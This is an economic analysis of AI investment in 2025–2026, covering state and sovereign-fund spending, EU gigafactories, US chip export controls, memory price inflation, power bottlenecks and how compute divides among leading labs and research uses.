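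The government also buys AI. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than the hyperscalers spend on capex in half a day.

Private companies also talk about a national race. When OpenAI announced the Stargate data center project in January 2025, it said the project would secure American leadership in AI and invest $500 billion over four years. The first shareholders were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. They presumably want a profit whether or not Stargate secures American leadership.

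Some new public investment consists of money the government had already promised. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, all of it from awards already made to Intel but not yet paid. The deal gave the government a stake in the company in return for the money, but did not increase the total it had promised.

#### The Gulf states

The largest figure comes from the United Arab Emirates, which promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The promise covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI and chips. It averages $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual output, so it is hard to believe unless it includes borrowed money, partners' money or proceeds from selling existing investments.

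Gulf funds' actual stakes in AI labs are far smaller. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has bought shares in xAI and Anthropic. Like other investors who back several labs, these funds probably want financial returns.

They also have a political reason to invest, because the Gulf states need US permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Investing in American AI probably makes such approvals easier to get.

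A sovereign fund can also spend a great deal without adding any compute. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock, Nvidia and other investors agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. That money goes to the previous owners, so the purchase enlarges the input pool only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have, or if the sellers reinvest the money in AI.

#### China

In its 2017 development plan, China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of world leadership by 2030. Much of the state's money has since gone into making chips domestically. Big Fund III, a national chip fund, began in 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Registered capital is money shareholders have promised to pay in, so it counts as committed rather than spent.

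A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Big Fund III was one of its founding investors, so adding the two funds would count some of the money twice.

China is using Big Fund III both to compete with the United States and to depend less on it, since China can't rely on buying chips from a country that wants to stay ahead of it. Some of this money exists because of American export controls. If Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, the government would have less reason to pay for alternatives.

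### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which are large computing centers for training and running AI models. Public money would cover about €10 billion of the cost and private investors about €20 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

Very little of this is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states should match. Any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which governments haven't agreed on. No winning bidder has received any money yet, because the EU will choose the winners in early 2027. It expects the sites to start operating within 18 months of that, so by the second half of 2028.

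The public contribution to the EU's AI gigafactories is a promise to buy computing time. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing organization, describes governments as an "anchor customer" that makes the projects less risky for private investors.

A promise like this can bring in investment that would not otherwise happen. Suppose a data center has to rent out 60 percent of its capacity to break even. Investors might refuse to build it if they see only an even chance of finding enough private customers. If governments promise to rent 30 percent, the data center needs only another 30 percent from private customers, which is much easier to find. But if investors were already confident of renting 60 percent to private customers, the promise would only increase the profit on a project they were going to build anyway.

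Some of the €30 billion for seven gigafactories is also not new, since the plan is largely an expansion of an earlier one. Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development* describes a €20 billion facility for up to five gigafactories that the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in February 2025.

Member states may draw on existing budgets too. On its *AI Gigafactories* page, the European Commission encourages them to combine national money with the EU's pandemic recovery fund and its cohesion funds, which support poorer regions. Moving €100 million from a road project to a gigafactory would increase AI investment by that amount but leave total public spending unchanged, while moving it from another AI program would increase neither.

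The EU's stated motive for funding AI gigafactories is mainly independence. It relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that European leaders worry about foreign suppliers' technology being "weaponized" against them, though the Commission also wants to close the gap with the United States and China. The worry about suppliers doesn't depend on who leads in AI, so Europe might want its own data centers even without a race.

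But the chips will still be American, as Stan notes. Europe will depend less on American cloud companies but will compete with other buyers for the same chips. According to Open Future, the tender sets a minimum of 75,000 chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, for a total of 600,000. Amazon alone installs more than 2 million AI chips a year, although many of these are its own designs and may be less powerful.

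The next table compares several of these sums with the capital spending of the four largest hyperscalers, which spent about $2.3 billion a day in the third quarter of 2026.

| | Status | Amount | Equivalent hyperscaler capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, public and private | Announced | $34 billion | 15 days |
| EU gigafactories, public share | Announced | $11 billion | 5 days |
| EU gigafactories, firm EU money | Committed | $1 billion | Half a day |
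| China's Big Fund III | Committed | $47 billion | 3 weeks |
| Humain's stake in xAI | Spent | $3 billion | Just over a day |

The first three rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The state programs would also spread their money over several years. They may matter a great deal to a European start-up or a Chinese chip maker, but they add little to the world's AI spending.

### Keeping chips from a rival

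Export controls work in the opposite direction. In January 2026 the US government slightly loosened its rules, allowing companies to apply to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that their sales won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. It also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received.

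These conditions treat the supply of chips as nearly fixed, so that a chip for China might mean one fewer for an American. If exporters met them, China would get only chips that Americans didn't want, and the extra sales would give chip makers a reason to expand. But when factories are full, almost any chip for China uses capacity that could have served an American customer, so the conditions could block most sales.

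Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. The US government restricted this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing export controls.

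According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed that also accounts for the precision of a chip's calculations. About 760 H200 chips would reach it. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) says the threshold is low enough for the rule to cover almost any AI data center.

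Suppliers also need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license to continue.

#### Moonshot and Z.AI

The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot was short of compute even before the rule, and in July it stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

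If each release remains as big an improvement as before, doubling the interval between releases would halve Moonshot's pace. Gan assumes that pace rises with the square root of research compute, so a delay this long would imply that Moonshot had lost three quarters of its research compute. Moonshot could offset some of the loss by shifting compute from customers to research, but it would then lose sales. It may also get licenses for some of its overseas capacity, which should shorten the delay.

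Rivals can withhold more than chips. The Business Times also reports that another Chinese lab, Z.AI, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing others from distilling their models. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. Restrictions can therefore encourage labs to use their compute more efficiently, though this probably makes up for only part of what they lose.

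### Where the chips go instead

Chips that Chinese companies can't use can still go to other customers. Data center owners in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) quotes the head of the company that tracks these prices, who says data centers are "trying to broker it into the US." This 7 percent fall could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if the rule had left more chips for everyone else.

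Over a longer period, controls can also reduce how many chips companies make. Suppose the world makes 100 units of compute a year and Chinese companies use 20 of them. After a complete ban, production at first stays at 100 and other buyers get all of it. But they will take the extra 20 only at lower prices, so chip makers build fewer factories. A few years later, those chip makers might produce 90 units a year, while China makes 5 that it wouldn't otherwise have made. The world then has 95 units a year instead of 100, with China's share down from 20 to 5 and everyone else's up from 80 to 90.

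If the most capable models keep coming from American labs, controls like these could speed up progress at the frontier even while slowing the growth of the world's compute. But they would also weaken some Chinese labs, such as Moonshot, and if fear of those labs is part of why American companies invest so much, the companies would have less reason to hurry.

In late 2026 the first effect of the rule may be larger than usual, because American companies are short of compute and will probably take much of what Chinese companies give up. The second effect depends on whether suppliers lose confidence. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt in shipments. Nvidia can send the unshipped chips elsewhere, but developers can't move a half-built data center out of Malaysia. Garcia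 Herrero expects the financiers behind such projects to lose out, because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is less than six days of hyperscaler capex, and it overstates the loss to the input pool because some of the business is only delayed and other customers may rent some of the chips. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls.

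### Separate supply chains

Countries that stop trusting one another also start making the same things separately. China pays for chip factories to replace Taiwanese ones, the United States subsidizes factories of its own, and Europe plans to spread its gigafactories over at least seven countries. Some of these places are expensive. According to McNeil, electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

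When rival states build separate supply chains, investment can rise while the amount of compute falls. Suppose one shared supply chain would cost $100 billion and make 10 million chips. If two rival countries each spend $70 billion on their own supply chain and make 4 million chips each, spending rises by 40 percent and the number of chips falls by 20 percent. Someone who looked only at spending would wrongly conclude that rivalry had increased the resources available for AI.

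*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two countries that build up their own AI resources and try to damage each other's. Each country's growth slows when it runs short of inputs such as chips, electricity or skilled workers. A country can grow for longer if it can get what it lacks from abroad, so cutting trade makes both countries reach their limits sooner, even before either attacks the other directly. The paper cites Iran's use of drones against data centers as an example of a direct attack. The model has no numbers, so it can't show whether countries add more by building than they destroy.

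Duplication may look less wasteful in the long run. A government that wants independence may pay for a factory that private chip makers would consider too risky. If China learns to make advanced chips cheaply, the world could eventually have more of them than it would have had without export controls. That would take years, and replacements for the chips that Moonshot loses this winter would arrive much too late for its next model.

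## How much of the money becomes chips, memory and power

When AI companies spend more, their suppliers can make more hardware or charge more for the same hardware. The mix depends on supply elasticity, which is how strongly supply responds to price.

If buyers spend 50 percent more on hardware and suppliers can't expand, the buyers get the same amount of hardware at a 50 percent higher price. If suppliers can expand freely at the same cost, the price doesn't change and the buyers get 50 percent more hardware.

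Most suppliers fall somewhere in between. If the elasticity *η* is the same at every price *P*, the quantity supplied grows in proportion to *P*^*η*. Spending is price times quantity, so it grows in proportion to *P*^(1 + *η*). Multiplying spending by *s* therefore multiplies the quantity of hardware by

*s*^(*η*/(1 + *η*))

With 50 percent more spending, the results are:

| Supply elasticity | Extra hardware | Rise in price |
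|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 36% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 50% | None |

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government research spending with researchers' pay and found that a good part of any increase in spending raised the pay of existing scientists and engineers instead of buying more research. This happened because most research money goes on salaries and training a physicist takes years. The effect was largest in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that earlier estimates of what research spending achieves might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that got no government money had to pay the higher salaries too, which crowded out some private research.

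Meta's pay offers to AI researchers fit this pattern well. But most AI money buys hardware, and factories can raise output faster than universities can train experienced researchers.

### Memory prices

Memory chip prices have risen the most. AI data centers use DRAM, which holds data while a processor works on it, and NAND flash, which stores data on solid-state drives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM that manufacturers stack in layers and place beside an AI processor.

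According to *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the chip market research firm TrendForce, contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and will rise about another 270 percent in 2026, a sixfold increase in 18 months. Solid-state drives for data centers will cost about four and a half times as much as in mid-2025. The increases have slowed, though. Server DRAM nearly doubled in price in the first quarter of 2026 but is forecast to rise only 3 to 8 percent in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026).

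A small shortage was enough to raise memory prices sharply. TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply fell only 1 to 2 percent short of demand in 2026, but servers can't run without memory, and cloud companies would rather pay several times the old price than leave a data center empty. In May, TrendForce (2026) forecast that DRAM revenue would reach $618.7 billion this year, four times as much as in 2025. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* attributes the growth in memory sales mainly to higher prices, since the amount shipped has risen little.

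TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow 27 percent in 2027. If that growth were entirely a response to the sixfold price increase, the price elasticity of supply would be about 0.13. The true figure is probably lower, because manufacturers fit more memory onto each wafer every year whatever the price.

AI companies can still get more memory than this suggests, even if total output doesn't grow, by outbidding makers of phones and personal computers. Memory manufacturers are giving priority to servers, and TrendForce expects HBM and server memory modules to take 51 percent of this year's DRAM output. Microsoft is buying memory for its data centers, but it also expects its Windows revenue from computer makers to fall by nearly a fifth this fiscal year, partly because expensive components have raised PC prices.

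### Memory's share of the spending

In April 2026, Microsoft expected to spend roughly $190 billion on capex this year and attributed $25 billion of that, or 13 percent, to higher component prices. If the other three large hyperscalers are paying extra in the same proportion, higher prices account for about $96 billion of the four companies' $730 billion.

SemiAnalysis said in April that total memory spending would make up about 30 percent of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from 8 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). In August, TrendForce put the 2026 share at 47 percent and forecast 68 percent for 2027.

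The investment bank RBC Capital Markets expected the largest hyperscalers to spend $237 billion on data center memory in 2026, up from $107 billion in 2025, according to Business Insider's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*. RBC estimated that the extra $130 billion was about 45 percent of the growth in their capex. It attributed roughly $98 billion of the increase to higher prices and the rest to larger purchases. The $98 billion is close to the $96 billion estimate based on Microsoft's figure, although RBC used lower capex plans of almost $600 billion.

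SemiAnalysis's and TrendForce's estimates differ partly because they were published four months apart. In April SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to more than double over the year, a forecast that now looks much too low for server DRAM. TrendForce has also followed the nine largest cloud providers rather than four. The two firms may also value the memory inside Nvidia's servers differently. Nvidia buys DRAM well below the market price, so valuing it at market prices makes memory a larger share of a server's cost.

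Total capex can also change through accounting alone. In July Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex figure from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing its investment plans. It now assumes its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15, so it will record more of its future leases as operating leases, which fall outside capex. The change raised memory's share of Microsoft's capex, although the company bought no more memory.

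Memory's share of spending can rise because its price rises or because buyers get more of it. Suppose factories can make enough memory for only 1 million servers a year, and each server costs $100,000, of which $10,000 is memory. If buyers raise their spending from $100 billion to $150 billion and other parts cost the same, they still get 1 million servers, and the memory makers collect the extra $50 billion. Memory now costs $60,000 per server, and its share has risen from 10 to 40 percent. The share would also be 40 percent if prices had stayed the same and buyers had bought six times as much memory for each server.

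### A rough limit on real growth

RBC's estimate allows a rough calculation of growth in real spending. Capex at the four largest hyperscalers is rising from $410 billion in 2025, by the Financial Times' count, to about $730 billion in 2026, an increase of $320 billion, or 78 percent. If higher prices accounted for 45 percent of that increase, or $144 billion, the companies would be buying $586 billion of hardware and buildings at 2025 prices, a real increase of 43 percent.

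The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. All of these figures are illustrative.

| What counts as a price increase | Amount | Real growth in capex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 78% |
| The part of memory's growth that RBC attributed to price | $109 billion | 52% |
| All of memory's growth, at 45 percent of the increase | $144 billion | 43% |
| Three quarters of memory's growth, if memory is 47 percent of capex | $177 billion | 35% |

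The last row is the roughest, because it combines TrendForce's share for 2026 with RBC's figure for 2025. The table also leaves out other costs that have risen, such as land and construction labor. Still, prices would have to rise much more than this to cancel out the extra money. Real spending has probably grown by between a third and a half.

In the formula for the pace of progress, *r* is the hardware that rivals get per dollar, relative to what a single developer would get. The ratio of real spending to actual spending is 0.85 in the second row and 0.80 in the third, close to the 0.83 in the opening example. But these ratios compare 2026 with 2025, so they would measure the effect of rivalry only if a single developer had kept spending at its 2025 level. A threatened leader that wanted to spend $700 billion would have driven up memory prices nearly as much as the rivals did.

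TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is far more pessimistic about how much the extra money would buy. TrendForce expects cloud companies' capex to rise another 50 percent and memory's share of it to rise from 47 to 68 percent. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Memory would account for $102 of that, up from $47, leaving $48 for everything else, down from $53. The 50 percent increase in spending would buy about 27 percent more memory, while spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall.

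I don't expect both halves of that forecast to hold, because companies with too little money left for processors have no use for the extra memory.

TrendForce says cloud companies could either raise their budgets again to get the processors they want or design systems that need less memory, for example by putting less HBM on future chips.

### Processors and packaging

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. Each processor then needs advanced packaging, which joins it to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia has booked an estimated 800,000 to 850,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) of TSMC's main packaging process for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). That is over half of the total, and AMD, Broadcom and Google compete for the rest. TSMC's packaging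 plants in the United States won't reach volume production until 2028.

The zero-sum view describes this kind of bottleneck well, because a packaging slot that goes to Google can't go to AMD. Memory manufacturers face a similar choice, because a wafer they use for HBM can't also become ordinary DRAM.

Shortages of cheap parts can also delay expensive machines. Tom's Hardware reports that TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments this year from 20 to 13 percent, because server makers were waiting 35 to 40 weeks for power management chips and small controllers. The 13 percent isn't directly comparable with the 78 percent rise in capex, because the forecast covers servers of every kind, and an AI server costs far more than an ordinary one and does far more computing.

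### Electricity

The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 in 2025, so consumption would grow about 16 percent a year. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding growth back. Planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support.

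Data centers' electricity use rose 17 percent in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while the four largest hyperscalers raised their capex by 64 percent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because capex pays for new data centers and electricity use includes all the old ones. More tellingly, IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central outlook for 2030 close to the one from 2025, despite the large increase in spending since then, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

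Large transformers now take about 128 weeks to arrive, so a company that orders one today will get it in mid-2029. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but the agency also lists gas turbines as a bottleneck.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) are much more optimistic in *Datacenters 2027*. They work at SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual construction sites, and they forecast that more than 50 gigawatts of data center capacity will open in 2027 alone, about as much as the whole world had built up to 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner has predicted about 25 gigawatts, but they reply that 40 campuses totaling over 24 gigawatts are already in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027, and that these are only a small share of the sites they follow.

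Their forecast is hard to reconcile with the International Energy Agency's. If 50 gigawatts of new data centers ran at 70 percent of capacity, they would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year. One year of construction would account for 60 percent of the growth the agency expects over five years. Even Gerstner's 25 gigawatts would account for 30 percent. Either many of these data centers will open late or stand partly empty, or the agency's projection is too low.

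Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors may replace power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Satya Nadella worried in 2025 about having chips that he couldn't plug in, but by 2028 a cloud company might have buildings with power and no chips to put in them. Spending on power plants would then add little compute until chip makers caught up.

### Growth in installed compute

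Physical measures avoid the problem of changing prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the chips that the main designers have delivered and converts them into H100-equivalents. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. For most of these estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom, and some of the chips may not yet be installed in a data center.

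Global AI computing power had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 13 percent of the January total.

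This is strong evidence that the extra money has done more than raise prices, but it doesn't show that the money bought all of the growth. If capex rises 78 percent and the computing power sold rises 150 percent, each dollar buys about 40 percent more computing power than the year before, even with expensive memory. Much of that gain comes from better chip designs, which a single developer could also have bought. For example, Broadcom's chip shipments rose about 65 percent in one quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

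In 2023, sales of computing power grew at a rate of roughly six times a year even though the hyperscalers' total capex fell. AI chips were still a small enough part of their budgets that the companies could buy more by cutting other projects. Since 2024, capex has risen by more than half every year, but sales of computing power have grown more slowly than in 2023. Some slowdown was inevitable after such a small start, but the contrast also shows that total capex tracks AI compute poorly over a year or two.

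Epoch AI finds that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year by the usual count of operations, but 4.6 times when it measures how well the hardware can run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on connections between chips. So some of the spending on expensive memory isn't wasted, because it makes each processor more useful. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

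### Factories that high prices pay for

Supporters of the mobilization view reasonably reply that high prices give manufacturers the money and a reason to build factories, so spending that looks wasteful in 2026 may lead to additional chips in 2028.

Memory makers were slow to respond. In November 2025, after prices had begun to climb, TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that DRAM makers would raise their capital spending by only 14 percent, from $53.7 billion to $61.3 billion. They planned to spend most of it on better manufacturing processes and HBM, which would add little to total output.

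Memory makers have since become more willing to invest. SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's trade association, projected in June that spending on equipment for memory factories would rise 29 percent in 2026 to $52 billion, and another 11 percent in 2027. DRAM makers account for $37 billion of the 2026 total.

DRAM manufacturers are still spending very little on equipment compared with what they earn. If DRAM revenue quadruples as TrendForce forecasts, spending on DRAM equipment will fall from about 19 percent of revenue in 2025 to 6 percent in 2026. For each extra $100 that customers pay for DRAM this year, manufacturers are spending less than $2 more on equipment. The proportion should rise later, because manufacturers can't install equipment in factories they haven't finished building. But most of this year's price increase is going into profits.

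New factories also take a long time to open. Micron is building a $9.6 billion HBM plant in Hiroshima, and SK hynix is expanding at two sites in South Korea, but neither company will get much output from these projects before 2027 or 2028. TrendForce expects new DRAM factories to increase production in the second half of 2027, but it still expects the DRAM shortage to worsen that year. Its *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) predicts that the NAND shortage will ease in the second half of the year.

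The International Energy Agency sees a similar delay in power. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it says that bottlenecks have made very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but that investment in relieving them could push data centers' electricity use above its forecasts after 2030.

Supply elasticity therefore rises with time. If it is 0.1 in the first year and 1 after three years, spending 50 percent more buys 4 percent more memory in the first year and 22 percent more after three. The larger increase depends on manufacturers believing that the spending will last. They have some reason to doubt it, since *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of possible overcapacity.

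#### Several buyers or one

It is less clear that competition among buyers prompted the expansion. SEMI attributes its higher projection to the leading cloud companies' rising capex plans and to strong demand for AI processors. Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?* goes further and attributes the boom in memory and processors to hyperscalers trying to outspend one another. But memory makers respond to the size of their orders, whatever the customers' reasons, so a single developer with the hyperscalers' combined budget would have prompted them to build much the same factories.

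Competition among buyers could still raise prices. Three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, and several cloud companies are bidding against one another for it. A very large customer can get a better price. Nvidia, for example, pays much less for DRAM than the cloud companies do. If there were only one AI developer, it might negotiate similar discounts and get more hardware for each dollar.

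Those discounts would also leave memory makers with less money for new factories and less reason to build them. Purchase guarantees from the developer could make up for this. Cloud companies have started to do something similar, and some of the long-term agreements they have signed since spring 2026 cap the price of memory. If manufacturers build factories because of agreements like these, buyers may be able to get more memory without paying six times the old price.

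## How much the added compute speeds up the frontier

Most AI chips are not used for frontier research. Leading labs may also use some of their research chips to repeat experiments that a rival finished months earlier. A large increase in compute may therefore advance the frontier only a little.

### Who uses the compute

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But the cloud companies rent out much of theirs, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

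| | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

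Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates their holdings mostly from their electricity capacity and spending. Its ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between the frontier lab and everything else.

No lab had a third of the total. If all five had merged, they would have had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI.

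The shares have changed since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. The Colossus 1 deal moved enough chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic to raise Anthropic's December total by a quarter and cut SpaceXAI's in half. That transfer could speed up the frontier, even without new chips, if Anthropic is closer to the frontier than SpaceXAI.

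### Customers, experiments and training runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development (R&D). OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a somewhat larger share for R&D. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that the company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion that year for R&D and $6.05 billion for serving customers. But OpenAI also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, and some of its payments to Microsoft may have been for other things.

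Little R&D compute goes into the training run that produces a finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 10% |
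| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 23% |

The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released. If OpenAI's ratio was the same in 2025, about $50 of every $100 it spent on compute that year went to serving customers, $5 to training the models it released, and $45 to this other development work.

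Serving customers and doing research are also becoming harder to separate, because labs now use their own models as research assistants. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use, measured at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

If a third of newly added compute goes to the leading labs, as Dwarkesh Patel assumed, and they all divide it between research and other uses as OpenAI did in 2025, only about a sixth of each year's new compute goes to frontier research. Total AI compute could therefore rise a lot without much change in research, or the other way around. The small research share doesn't by itself weaken the case for mobilization, since a single developer would also have customers to serve.

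The split of R&D compute between final training runs and other work matters more for duplication. Each lab has to train its own model, even if it knows everything its rivals know. With three equal labs, two of every three final runs are in a sense redundant. But final runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute, so merging the labs would save about 7 percent of it by eliminating the redundant runs. The remaining 90 percent could be almost all duplication or almost none, depending on how much the labs learn from one another.

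### Why twice the research brings less than twice the progress

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that turns research effort into new knowledge. Charles Jones and John Williams used this one in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998):

new knowledge per year = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*R* is research effort, *A* is the stock of existing knowledge and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. The exponent *λ* is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. If *λ* is 1, doubling research effort doubles the flow of new knowledge. If it is 0.75, doubling the effort increases the flow by 68 percent, and if it is 0.5, by only 41 percent, because the additional researchers often look for things that others are already about to find.

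Extra research can be worthwhile even when some of it duplicates other work. Jones and Williams accounted for duplication and still concluded that the United States should have spent at least two to four times as much on research as it did.

But their exponent covers all research together, so it can't be used to compare one large lab with several small ones. A single AI developer would also duplicate some work, since two of its teams can easily pursue the same idea. But its managers could find out and stop one of them, which managers at OpenAI can't do with a team at Anthropic.

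A spillover, the opposite of duplication, is knowledge that helps other developers who did not pay for it. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, separated spillovers from business stealing, in which a firm's research takes customers and profits from its rivals. The two effects are difficult to separate because the same research can both help a rival and take business from it.

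"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" uses data on American companies from 1981 to 2001 to measure how close firms are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and in the market, based on the industries they sell in. IBM, for example, might share a technology with a company it never competes with for customers. Research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's productivity and market value, while research by its competitors lowered its market value. To check that the research was the cause, the paper uses changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

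The spillovers were much larger. An extra dollar of research returned about 55 percent a year to society and 21 percent to the firm that paid for it.

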